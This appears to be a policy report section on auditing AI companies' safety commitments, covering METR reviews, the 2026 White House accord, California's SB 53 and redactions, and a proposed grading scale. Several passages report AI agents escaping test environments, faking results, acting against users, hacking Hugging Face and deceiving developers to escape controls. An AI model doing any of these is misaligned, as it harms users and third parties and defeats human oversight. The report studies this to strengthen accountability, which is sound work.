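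OpenAI could redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement. Any reviewer could include such a statement to let readers know whether the redactions matter without revealing confidential information. But it covers only what the company removed from the text, not evidence the reviewers never saw.

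After the investigation, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wants these researchers to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Without the arrangement METR proposes, each company would decide which of its own incidents deserve an outside investigation and how long the investigators may stay.

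### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Brundage and colleagues' view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the properties of particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and a starting point for all advanced AI |
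| 2 | More about risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More again, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's two 2026 reviews of Anthropic probably belong at the first level. Each mainly covered one model, and METR often worked from Anthropic's summaries. The *Frontier Risk Report* was broader because it examined how four companies used AI agents internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use, security and decision-making as well as the models a company sells, because a model can cause harm before its release.

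The scale would be useful mainly for warning readers how limited an audit was. At present, two companies can both announce that an "independent audit" found no serious problems, even if one auditor read documents for a day and the other tested live systems for a month. A stated level would let readers tell these audits apart. Readers would also need an expiry date for each finding, since a change to a model can make it obsolete within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

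Current reviews fall far short of the proof that the top level requires. Until auditors can rule out serious deception, a favourable report still depends partly on the company's honesty. Several of the authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from a larger market for audits.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this.

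An evaluator who works inside a company for months could follow a decision as it develops, and would have more time than the investigators had in August. But the evaluator could still lack permission to run a particular model, attend a particular meeting or publish a criticism, and might also grow close to the people under review.

A broader promise came on 29 September, when President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. All except xAI had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. The Accord describes four layers of control, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

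1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

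The Accord specifies more clearly than the 2023 commitments who inside a company is responsible for checking its controls. It separates the people who run the controls from those who test them, which is ordinary practice in banking and other regulated industries. But it is only about a page long and leaves most of the terms of an audit to the companies. The table draws on the National Law Review's analysis and the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

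| Question | What the Accord says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the auditor? | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Who chooses and pays the auditor, what qualifications they need, and what counts as independent |
| What standard applies? | Whether controls are "operating as intended"; the companies will meet to develop standards | How to test the controls, and how strong they must be |
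| What access does the auditor get? | Nothing specific | Which records, systems, models and staff the auditor may examine |
| Who reads the report? | The board committee | Whether the public or any government body sees it |
| What follows a bad report? | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem | Any deadline, delay to a launch, or penalty |

The phrase "operating as intended" matters most, because each company decides what it intends. Suppose a company wants its monitoring to sample one in a hundred conversations with a model. If the monitoring does that reliably, the auditor could report that the control is operating as intended without judging whether one in a hundred is enough. Requiring the auditor to comment on the strength of each control would close this gap, but the companies will write the standards themselves.

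The Accord uses a form of tiered disclosure in which the only named reader outside the company is the auditor who writes the report. A board committee's access is useful because the committee can overrule managers. But directors also have a duty to the company's owners, who may lose money if a launch is late. If the committee accepts a risk, no one else outside the company has to be told that the auditor objected.

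One argument for leaving so much open is that AI changes quickly, so detailed government rules might soon be out of date. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and test them independently could stay relevant longer than a rule about how to build a model. The pace of change is a good reason not to fix the technical tests in advance, but a weaker reason to leave out who may audit or whether anyone must publish the result, since neither depends much on how the technology develops.

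Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor. The signatories say they are committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them, and that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

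In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She describes an evaluator who helped design the controls under review, accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Nothing in the Accord clearly rules this out. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and her recommendations of minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation could bring the firm business. Her criticism still holds, and the National Law Review makes much the same point about independence.

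### Costs, leaks and who chooses the reviewer

A review costs a company more than the reviewer's fee. Homewood and colleagues note that managers must negotiate its terms, employees must sit for interviews, and lawyers may have to check which documents the company hands over. Some of these costs are the same however narrow the review is, so they are hardest on small companies. A company can save money by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer and by finding the easy problems itself before the review starts.

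Cost is a poor excuse for the largest developers to avoid a review. The $400,000 of model use in August was a small sum for OpenAI, but many non-profit reviewers would struggle to pay it. If reviewers depend on the company for computing power, the company can limit an investigation without withholding any documents. Agreeing on a fixed budget before the review starts, and giving the reviewer control of it, would reduce this problem.

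The risk of leaks is more serious. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access sensitive data belonging to the bank Capital One. An AI company's secrets might attract thieves with far more money and skill. The usual safeguards are to record every file a reviewer opens, divide the work so that no reviewer sees everything, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

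These safeguards make a review slower and sometimes weaker. A reviewer who can read a document only in the company's offices has less time with it and can't easily show it to a colleague with the right expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. After the misleading account at OpenAI, auditors should be wary of such summaries unless they can check a random sample of them against the originals. A reviewer rarely needs a copy of the model weights, since testing who can access them doesn't require one.

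Independence is harder to protect, because the company normally chooses the reviewer and decides whether to invite them back. This affects non-profits too, since even one that charges nothing may want access to the next model. Reputation gives reviewers a reason not to be lenient, because a company that wants people to believe the result has little use for a reviewer known for leniency. METR's published criticisms suggest that this incentive can work, but METR is unusually well known. A new firm with one big customer would have less to lose by being lenient.

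Brundage and colleagues propose that reviewers disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body would take time to set up, and they admit that ways of reducing auditors' dependence on the companies' money still need urgent work.

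Companies could adopt some of the other safeguards immediately. METR describes its access to Anthropic in detail but doesn't say whether Anthropic paid for the work, and one sentence in each review would fix that. Anthropic could give up its veto and still redact anything dangerous or commercially sensitive. It would lose only the power to suppress a review for other reasons, such as embarrassment.

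## California's law: published frameworks with permitted redactions

The accord of September 2026 creates no legal duty, but California had already made one kind of voluntary promise legally binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers write the framework themselves and may black out parts of it. The law took effect in January 2026, and by 10 February a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it.

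### Who must publish, and who can read what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It imposes the most duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers don't always disclose how much computing they used, so outsiders can't always tell whether the law covers a model. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify who is covered.

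A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company with an undemanding framework complies as long as it follows it. The company can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law would therefore permit a rewrite like the one in which Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

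The law creates several other documents, and the public can read only some of them.

| Document | What the public sees | What state officials see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The published text, with any redactions | The same, unless the attorney general obtains the full text |
| Report on each new model, due by the day of release | The published text, with any redactions | The same, unless the attorney general obtains the full text |
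| Summary of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | Nothing | The summary, which goes to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident, due within 15 days of discovery | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | The report, which goes to the same office |
| Employee's report to the attorney general | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | The report |
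| Test results and internal messages | Nothing | Nothing, unless the attorney general obtains them |

The legislature kept the middle three documents confidential because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold a description of an unfixed weakness, though it wouldn't apply equally to every report.

The deadline for model reports prohibits delays like Google's in 2025, when it published a model card 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calling such a release "experimental" would probably not exempt it, because the law covers any release to outsiders for their use, except one made mainly for development or evaluation. But the report need only summarise the company's risk assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so Google could still leave out the testers' names.

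A large developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework. This matters because outsiders often have only the company's word to go on. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that wrongly believed its filters were on, as Anthropic did, might escape liability for saying so if it had checked them with reasonable care.

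Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face them. Neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services has to audit a framework or publish a grade for compliance. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, which is much less than publishing grades as the NTSB does.

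### What a company may black out

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

California's rule for redactions is stricter than the exemption that covered Facebook's privacy assessments, which depends mainly on whether the owner keeps the information private. It is also stricter than Anthropic's own rule for risk reports, because commercial sensitivity alone doesn't justify a redaction. The information has to be a trade secret or fall under another permitted ground.

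The company itself decides whether a redaction meets the law's test, and no official has to approve it. The duty to explain a redaction is weakest where the company can argue that even an explanation would reveal too much. The law gives nobody an express right to inspect the unredacted text that the company keeps, so an attorney general who wants it has to use general investigative powers, such as a subpoena.

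A company can avoid even these duties by writing less. If it redacts a number, it has to justify the redaction and keep the number, but neither duty applies if it writes only that it will act when a model becomes "substantially more capable", because it has redacted nothing. Leaving a fact out of a summary doesn't count as a redaction either. Vague wording may therefore hide more than redaction does, since an official who obtains the full document will find the same vague sentence.

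### A redacted threshold

Suppose a company's framework requires continuous human monitoring of any released model that completes more than 20 of the company's 50 hacking tests. The company redacts the number 20 from the published version, explaining that it would help attackers choose which models to target. It then releases a model that completed 23 tests, skips the required monitoring, and states in its public report that the model stayed below the threshold.

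| Who is checking | Evidence available | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The redacted framework, the reason given for the redaction, and the public report | That a threshold exists and that the company claims the model stayed below it |
| The attorney general | The full framework and the test results, if the office demands and receives both | That the model exceeded the limit, that the company released it without the monitoring, and that the public report was wrong |
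| An employee who ran the tests | The score and the limit, both known from work | That the model exceeded the limit, though perhaps not what monitoring the company had in place |

The attorney general could treat the missing monitoring and the false statement as two violations, with a combined maximum penalty of $2 million. But the office would first need a reason to ask, and nothing in the public documents would give it one. The duty to keep records would help only partly, because it covers the number the company redacted but not the test results, unless those also appeared in a redacted passage.

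The company could also raise the limit to 25 before the release. If the change was material, it would have to publish the new version with a justification, but readers would find the number redacted in both versions. Only someone with both unredacted versions could tell that the company had raised the limit just enough for the model to pass.

In this example the company could meet its security concern with less secrecy by publishing the limit and keeping the test questions private. A would-be attacker learns little from the number 20 without knowing how hard the tests are.

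### Employees as a route around missing documents

The employee in the example could report the company without waiting for anyone to demand a document. SB 53 bars a developer from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from taking such information to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to address it. It also bars the developer from retaliating against them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law.

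The second ground is more useful for checking commitments. A large developer that ignores its own framework violates SB 53, so the employee doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. The employee would only need good reason to think that the limit was 20, the score was 23 and the monitoring was missing.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding those accused of wrongdoing.

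These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across the test results in other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Because the definition mentions only employees, the protections may not help a contractor or an outside reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement. The attorney general may receive a protected report, but journalists and the public aren't listed as recipients, so someone who tells a newspaper about the hidden limit takes a greater risk.

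The public may not learn much from a protected report, because it is exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general can share it with other parts of government or use it in a lawsuit, but otherwise it may appear only as part of an anonymised total. Reporting also depends on somebody knowing about the breach and being willing to report it. If one team knows the limit and another knows the score, perhaps nobody below senior management will see the problem.

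### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, and did not involve redactions. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first release the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

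The framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said the model hadn't shown such autonomy.

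Both sides agreed that a model with high cyber risk and long-range autonomy would need the safeguards. They disagreed about a model with high cyber risk alone, which is how OpenAI classified this one. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI should have added the safeguards whatever its autonomy tests showed, but under OpenAI's reading, whether it needed to depends on those tests.

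OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

The timing of the clarification matters because a company that can clarify a promise when its compliance is in question has a good deal of control over whether it counts as having kept it. If OpenAI's explanation changed the framework, the company had to publish the revised version and a justification. If the explanation only restated what the framework had always meant, earlier drafts or messages among the framework's writers might show that. Those documents are internal, so even a dispute about a published sentence could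 depend on evidence that outsiders can't see.

The evidence about autonomy was uncertain too. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI cautiously treated the new model as if it had crossed the cyber threshold, but concluded that it lacked the autonomy that would have required more safeguards. This difference could be justified if the autonomy tests were much clearer than the cyber tests, and a reviewer with the full results could judge whether they were.

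The law's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements may protect OpenAI's public claim that it complied, but the exception covers only statements. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have broken its duty to follow the framework even though it sincerely believed it had complied.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies. They choose their own plan and may change it, but must follow it and be honest about it. The dispute suggests that even these duties are hard to enforce when a company also chooses the plan's wording. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint appears to have become public since, so outsiders can't tell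 whether the state rejected it, is still investigating or never took it up.

### What the attorney general could obtain

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is probably largely because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers stolen model weights and loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

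Under SB 53, a company therefore would not have to report that a thief had copied its most valuable model, as long as nobody was injured. That August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and he sued the company on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. The older laws may offer stronger remedies. According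 to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from practices he considers risky.

His account of the subpoenas suggests limits on what an official can establish in practice. He alleges that OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office still didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions". CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the suit as partly about obstruction.

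OpenAI disputes these allegations. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He added, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office during the inquiry that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The public learned this because the attorney general put it in a lawsuit. If he had kept the admission confidential, as SB 53 would keep an incident report, readers of OpenAI's own publications might have had no way to know how many incidents those publications left out.

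### Europe and Illinois

The European Union relies more on a regulator and less on publication. Developers that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries of these documents when that is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. In the example of the redacted threshold, the AI Office should receive the number even if it doesn't suspect a breach, while the public might not see that a number was missing.

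Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, has also been able to enforce the rules behind the code. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the AI Office much better placed to check companies' reports than California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives only summaries about risks from internal use. But requests for documents need not be public, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a regulator is checking the reports carefully or just filing them away.

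Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a company could comply by describing very limited use. A yearly audit could uncover the score of 23 without a complaint, a subpoena or a whistleblower, provided the auditor could see both the hidden limit and the test results. The public would benefit only if the published findings included at least the auditor's conclusion and a list of the parts of the framework the auditor tested. Publishing these would not require the company to reveal the limit.

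## Grading AI developers' commitments: a worked example

California officials can sue a developer that ignores its own safety framework, but nobody there has to publish a grade for each promise. The scale below shows what such grades could look like. It combines parts of the systems used by the NTSB, the GAO and the Oversight Board, and no public body or company has adopted it.

### A scale in two parts

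Each promise gets one grade for the company's position and another for its actions, because either can change without the other. Tesla improved its driver monitoring without ever accepting the NTSB's recommendation. Meta has accepted many recommendations but has not proved that it carried them out.

| Part | Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Accepted | The company has made the promise and still stands by its wording |
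| Position | Declined | The company has refused the action, or has never promised it when asked |
| Position | Reworded | The company still promises something similar, but its new text or announced plan asks less of it |
| Position | Withdrawn | The company has dropped the promise; any replacement gets its own entry |
| Implementation | Shown publicly | Anyone can check the evidence |
| Implementation | Confirmed by a reviewer with access | An outsider has examined non-public evidence and published the result |
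| Implementation | Claimed only | The company says it has done the work, but no outsider has reported checking |
| Implementation | Contradicted | Evidence, sometimes from the company itself, shows that it did not do what it promised |
| Implementation | Not yet triggered | The promise depends on a condition, and the evidence suggests that the condition has not occurred |

The grader counts implementation as verified if public evidence shows it or a reviewer confirms it. The grader leaves the implementation grade blank if the company has said nothing and no other evidence exists, or if the company has offered only a plan. The NTSB would call a good plan acceptable, but a commitment is already a plan, so giving credit for a second one would count the same promise twice.

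The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Database* gives the date of each recommendation and, for closed ones, the closing date. An entry for a company's commitment would also need the date of the latest evidence and the commitment's exact wording, because the company can change it.

### Five sample grades

The table grades OpenAI on three commitments and Anthropic on two, using evidence available at the end of November 2026. Each company is graded on the commitments where the evidence is most informative, so the table doesn't rank the companies.

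| Commitment | Company | Position | Implementation | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | OpenAI | Accepted | Shown publicly | OpenAI removes the framework, or changes its policy without publishing the new version |
| Publish safety results at release | OpenAI | Accepted | Shown publicly, for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 | A late or missing report for a later release, which would get its own grade |
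| Restrict access to model weights | Anthropic | Accepted | Claimed only | A reviewer compares the live permissions list with people's jobs and publishes the result |
| Withhold a model above a threshold unless safeguards are adequate | Anthropic | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Not yet triggered at that date | Evidence that an earlier model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards |
| Appoint an outside auditor, with access like an employee's | OpenAI | Reworded | Shown publicly, for a narrower version | OpenAI widens the access, or says that it won't |

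OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a progress update for the Paris summit, and METR includes the framework in its index. OpenAI has since added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under California's law. A grader should record which document contains each promise, because a promise could be lost in the move from one to the other. This grade covers only whether OpenAI published its framework. A separate entry is needed for whether OpenAI followed the framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The implementation grade in that entry would stay blank because OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about what the framework required. Some of the progress update is too vague to grade, such as OpenAI's statement that it advances safety through "rigorous internal processes".

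OpenAI published safety results with its August update to GPT-5.6, including, for the first time, separate tests of how its models behave with users under 18. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI published the results, but outsiders can't confirm that they are correct, because OpenAI reported on its own models. The timing would have been harder to grade in early 2025, because the Seoul text sets no date for such reports. California's deadline now gives graders a clear test.

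Anthropic has described ten controls on model weights and attached hidden caveats to six of them. No outside reviewer appears to have published a check of those controls against the company's systems. Habryka's criticism doesn't justify a grade of "contradicted", because it concerned how many insiders the security standard leaves out, not whether people had access they didn't need. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a one for limiting access and Anthropic a zero. On the scale used here, both companies' claims would get the same grade, because OpenAI's evidence was also its own description.

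A reviewer could borrow a method from the Oversight Board to decide what to ask for. Shiffman and colleagues explain that the Board looks at what is visible on Meta's platforms and works out which internal data the company probably holds. Anthropic says that privileged accounts must re-authenticate every hour, so its systems must identify which accounts are privileged. The reviewer could ask how many people have a privileged account and how many of them need it for their work.

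Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause stays on the list after its withdrawal so that readers can still find it. Its grade is "not yet triggered", the least certain of the five implementation grades. The grade relies on Anthropic's statement that the situation it feared hadn't arisen, and the company's own tests for biological risk had been too ambiguous to show whether it had.

The promises that replaced the pledge would get "accepted" and a blank. They apply only to what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, and outsiders now disagree with the company about how close its models are to that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought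 Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" also looked crossed, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even if she is right, whether Anthropic has to delay anything depends on what its competitors have. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy, which might fill the blank with at least a claim.

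OpenAI's use of outside assessors shows how a company can change what a promise means without editing its text. In September Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms its part and describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. This is good evidence that OpenAI has appointed outsiders.

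The assessors have less access than Altman pledged. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. If it does, the position could return to "accepted".

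ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord but not Altman's pledge, which the announcement didn't mention. The two promises therefore need separate entries. The Accord entry would leave implementation blank until an assessor reports on whether OpenAI's controls work. Goodfire's research may not help much with that, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

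Three of the five implementation grades are "shown publicly". Those three are for promises to publish a document or name an assessor, which outsiders can easily see. The promises about model weights and dangerous models would do the most to prevent harm, but neither has a verified grade. It would therefore be a mistake to report that the companies kept 60% of their promises.

### How much the unproved claims leave open

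With a longer list of promises, the grades do allow a useful calculation. Let v be the share of promises with verified implementation, and c the share that the company only claims to have implemented. If every unproved claim is false, the implemented share is v. If every one is true, it is v + c. So:

v ≤ implemented share ≤ v + c

This holds only if the verified grades are right and the company did nothing that it declined to do. Tesla's case shows how the second condition can fail.

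In December 2023, 41% of the Oversight Board's closed recommendations had proof of full or partial implementation, and another 29% had only Meta's claim of implementation. The implemented share was therefore between 41% and 70%. In August 2025 the range was narrower, 47% to 68%.

The result also depends on what counts as implemented and which recommendations the grader includes. Recommendations that Meta had only partly implemented account for 15 of the 41 percentage points. If only complete work counts, the range for December 2023 becomes 26% to 55%. Across all 242 recommendations the Board had issued by then, Shiffman and colleagues report 27% with proof of implementation and 19% with only a claim, which gives a range of 27% to 46%. That range is lower mainly because Meta was still working on a third of the recommendations.

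A reviewer could narrow the range by checking a sample of the unproved claims. If a share p of them is true, the estimate becomes v + pc. If half the claims in the sample turned out to be true, the estimate for December 2023 would be:

41% + 0.5 × 29% = 55.5%

The reliability of this depends on who picks the sample. Meta had about 46 unproved claims at the time. Suppose a reviewer chose 20 at random and found that ten were true. With 95% confidence, the implemented share would lie between about 51% and 60%. If Meta had chosen the 20 instead, the reviewer couldn't assume that the other 26 were similar. Anywhere from none to all of them might be true, so the range would be 47% to 64%.

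The scores for the 2023 White House commitments don't allow an upper limit like this, because a zero can mean either that the company failed to act or that it said nothing. On model weight security, the companies passed 8 of 48 tests. They might have done what the other 40 tests required without describing it, so the true share could be as high as 100%. The 8 passes don't provide a firm lower limit either, since they rest largely on the companies' own descriptions and would mostly be graded "claimed only" on the combined scale.

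Someone could partly fix this by reading the reasons Wang and colleagues published for every score. If 10 of the 40 zeros were cases where the company admitted it hadn't done the work, the upper limit would fall to 38 out of 48, or 79%. The remaining zeros would still be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues note that companies often retire old documents or bury important ones several layers deep on their websites, so the scorers may have missed some public evidence.

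### What carries over from government

The NTSB and GAO grade agencies against recommendations they wrote themselves. A grader of AI commitments has to use the company's wording and track every edit to it. Recording the version helps with edits, but not with commitments too vague to test. For those, the grader could state in advance what evidence would be enough to show the commitment was kept, as the Oversight Board does. The company could then publicly accept or reject that measure.

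Access to evidence is a bigger difference. GAO can sue for an agency's records, while a reviewer inside an AI company has only the rights the company agrees to. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly.

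Not all of Anthropic's reviewers have these rights. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. A reviewer in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable result from that tier deserves less weight, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Graders who mark a commitment "confirmed by a reviewer" should therefore note whether the company could have blocked publication of the review.

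Government grading is also slow. GAO waits several years before it calculates an implementation rate, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period. Even METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers. A grade for an AI company needs an expiry date that suits the promise being graded. A grade for a framework can last until the next version, while a grade for safety results covers a single release. A check on who can access the model weights might be valid for three months, since people change jobs and engineers build new systems.

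Reviewers can publish a grade without the evidence behind it, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe. McCandlish accepted that "this makes it harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

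His argument is reasonable, but how much the secrecy matters depends on the question. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different number from the same documents, but nobody else can see them to try. Checking who has access to model weights is much simpler. If a reviewer reports that everyone on the permissions list has a job that requires access, few readers would interpret the list differently, so they lose little by not seeing the names. Grades published without their evidence therefore work best for promises that someone has already broken down into concrete controls.

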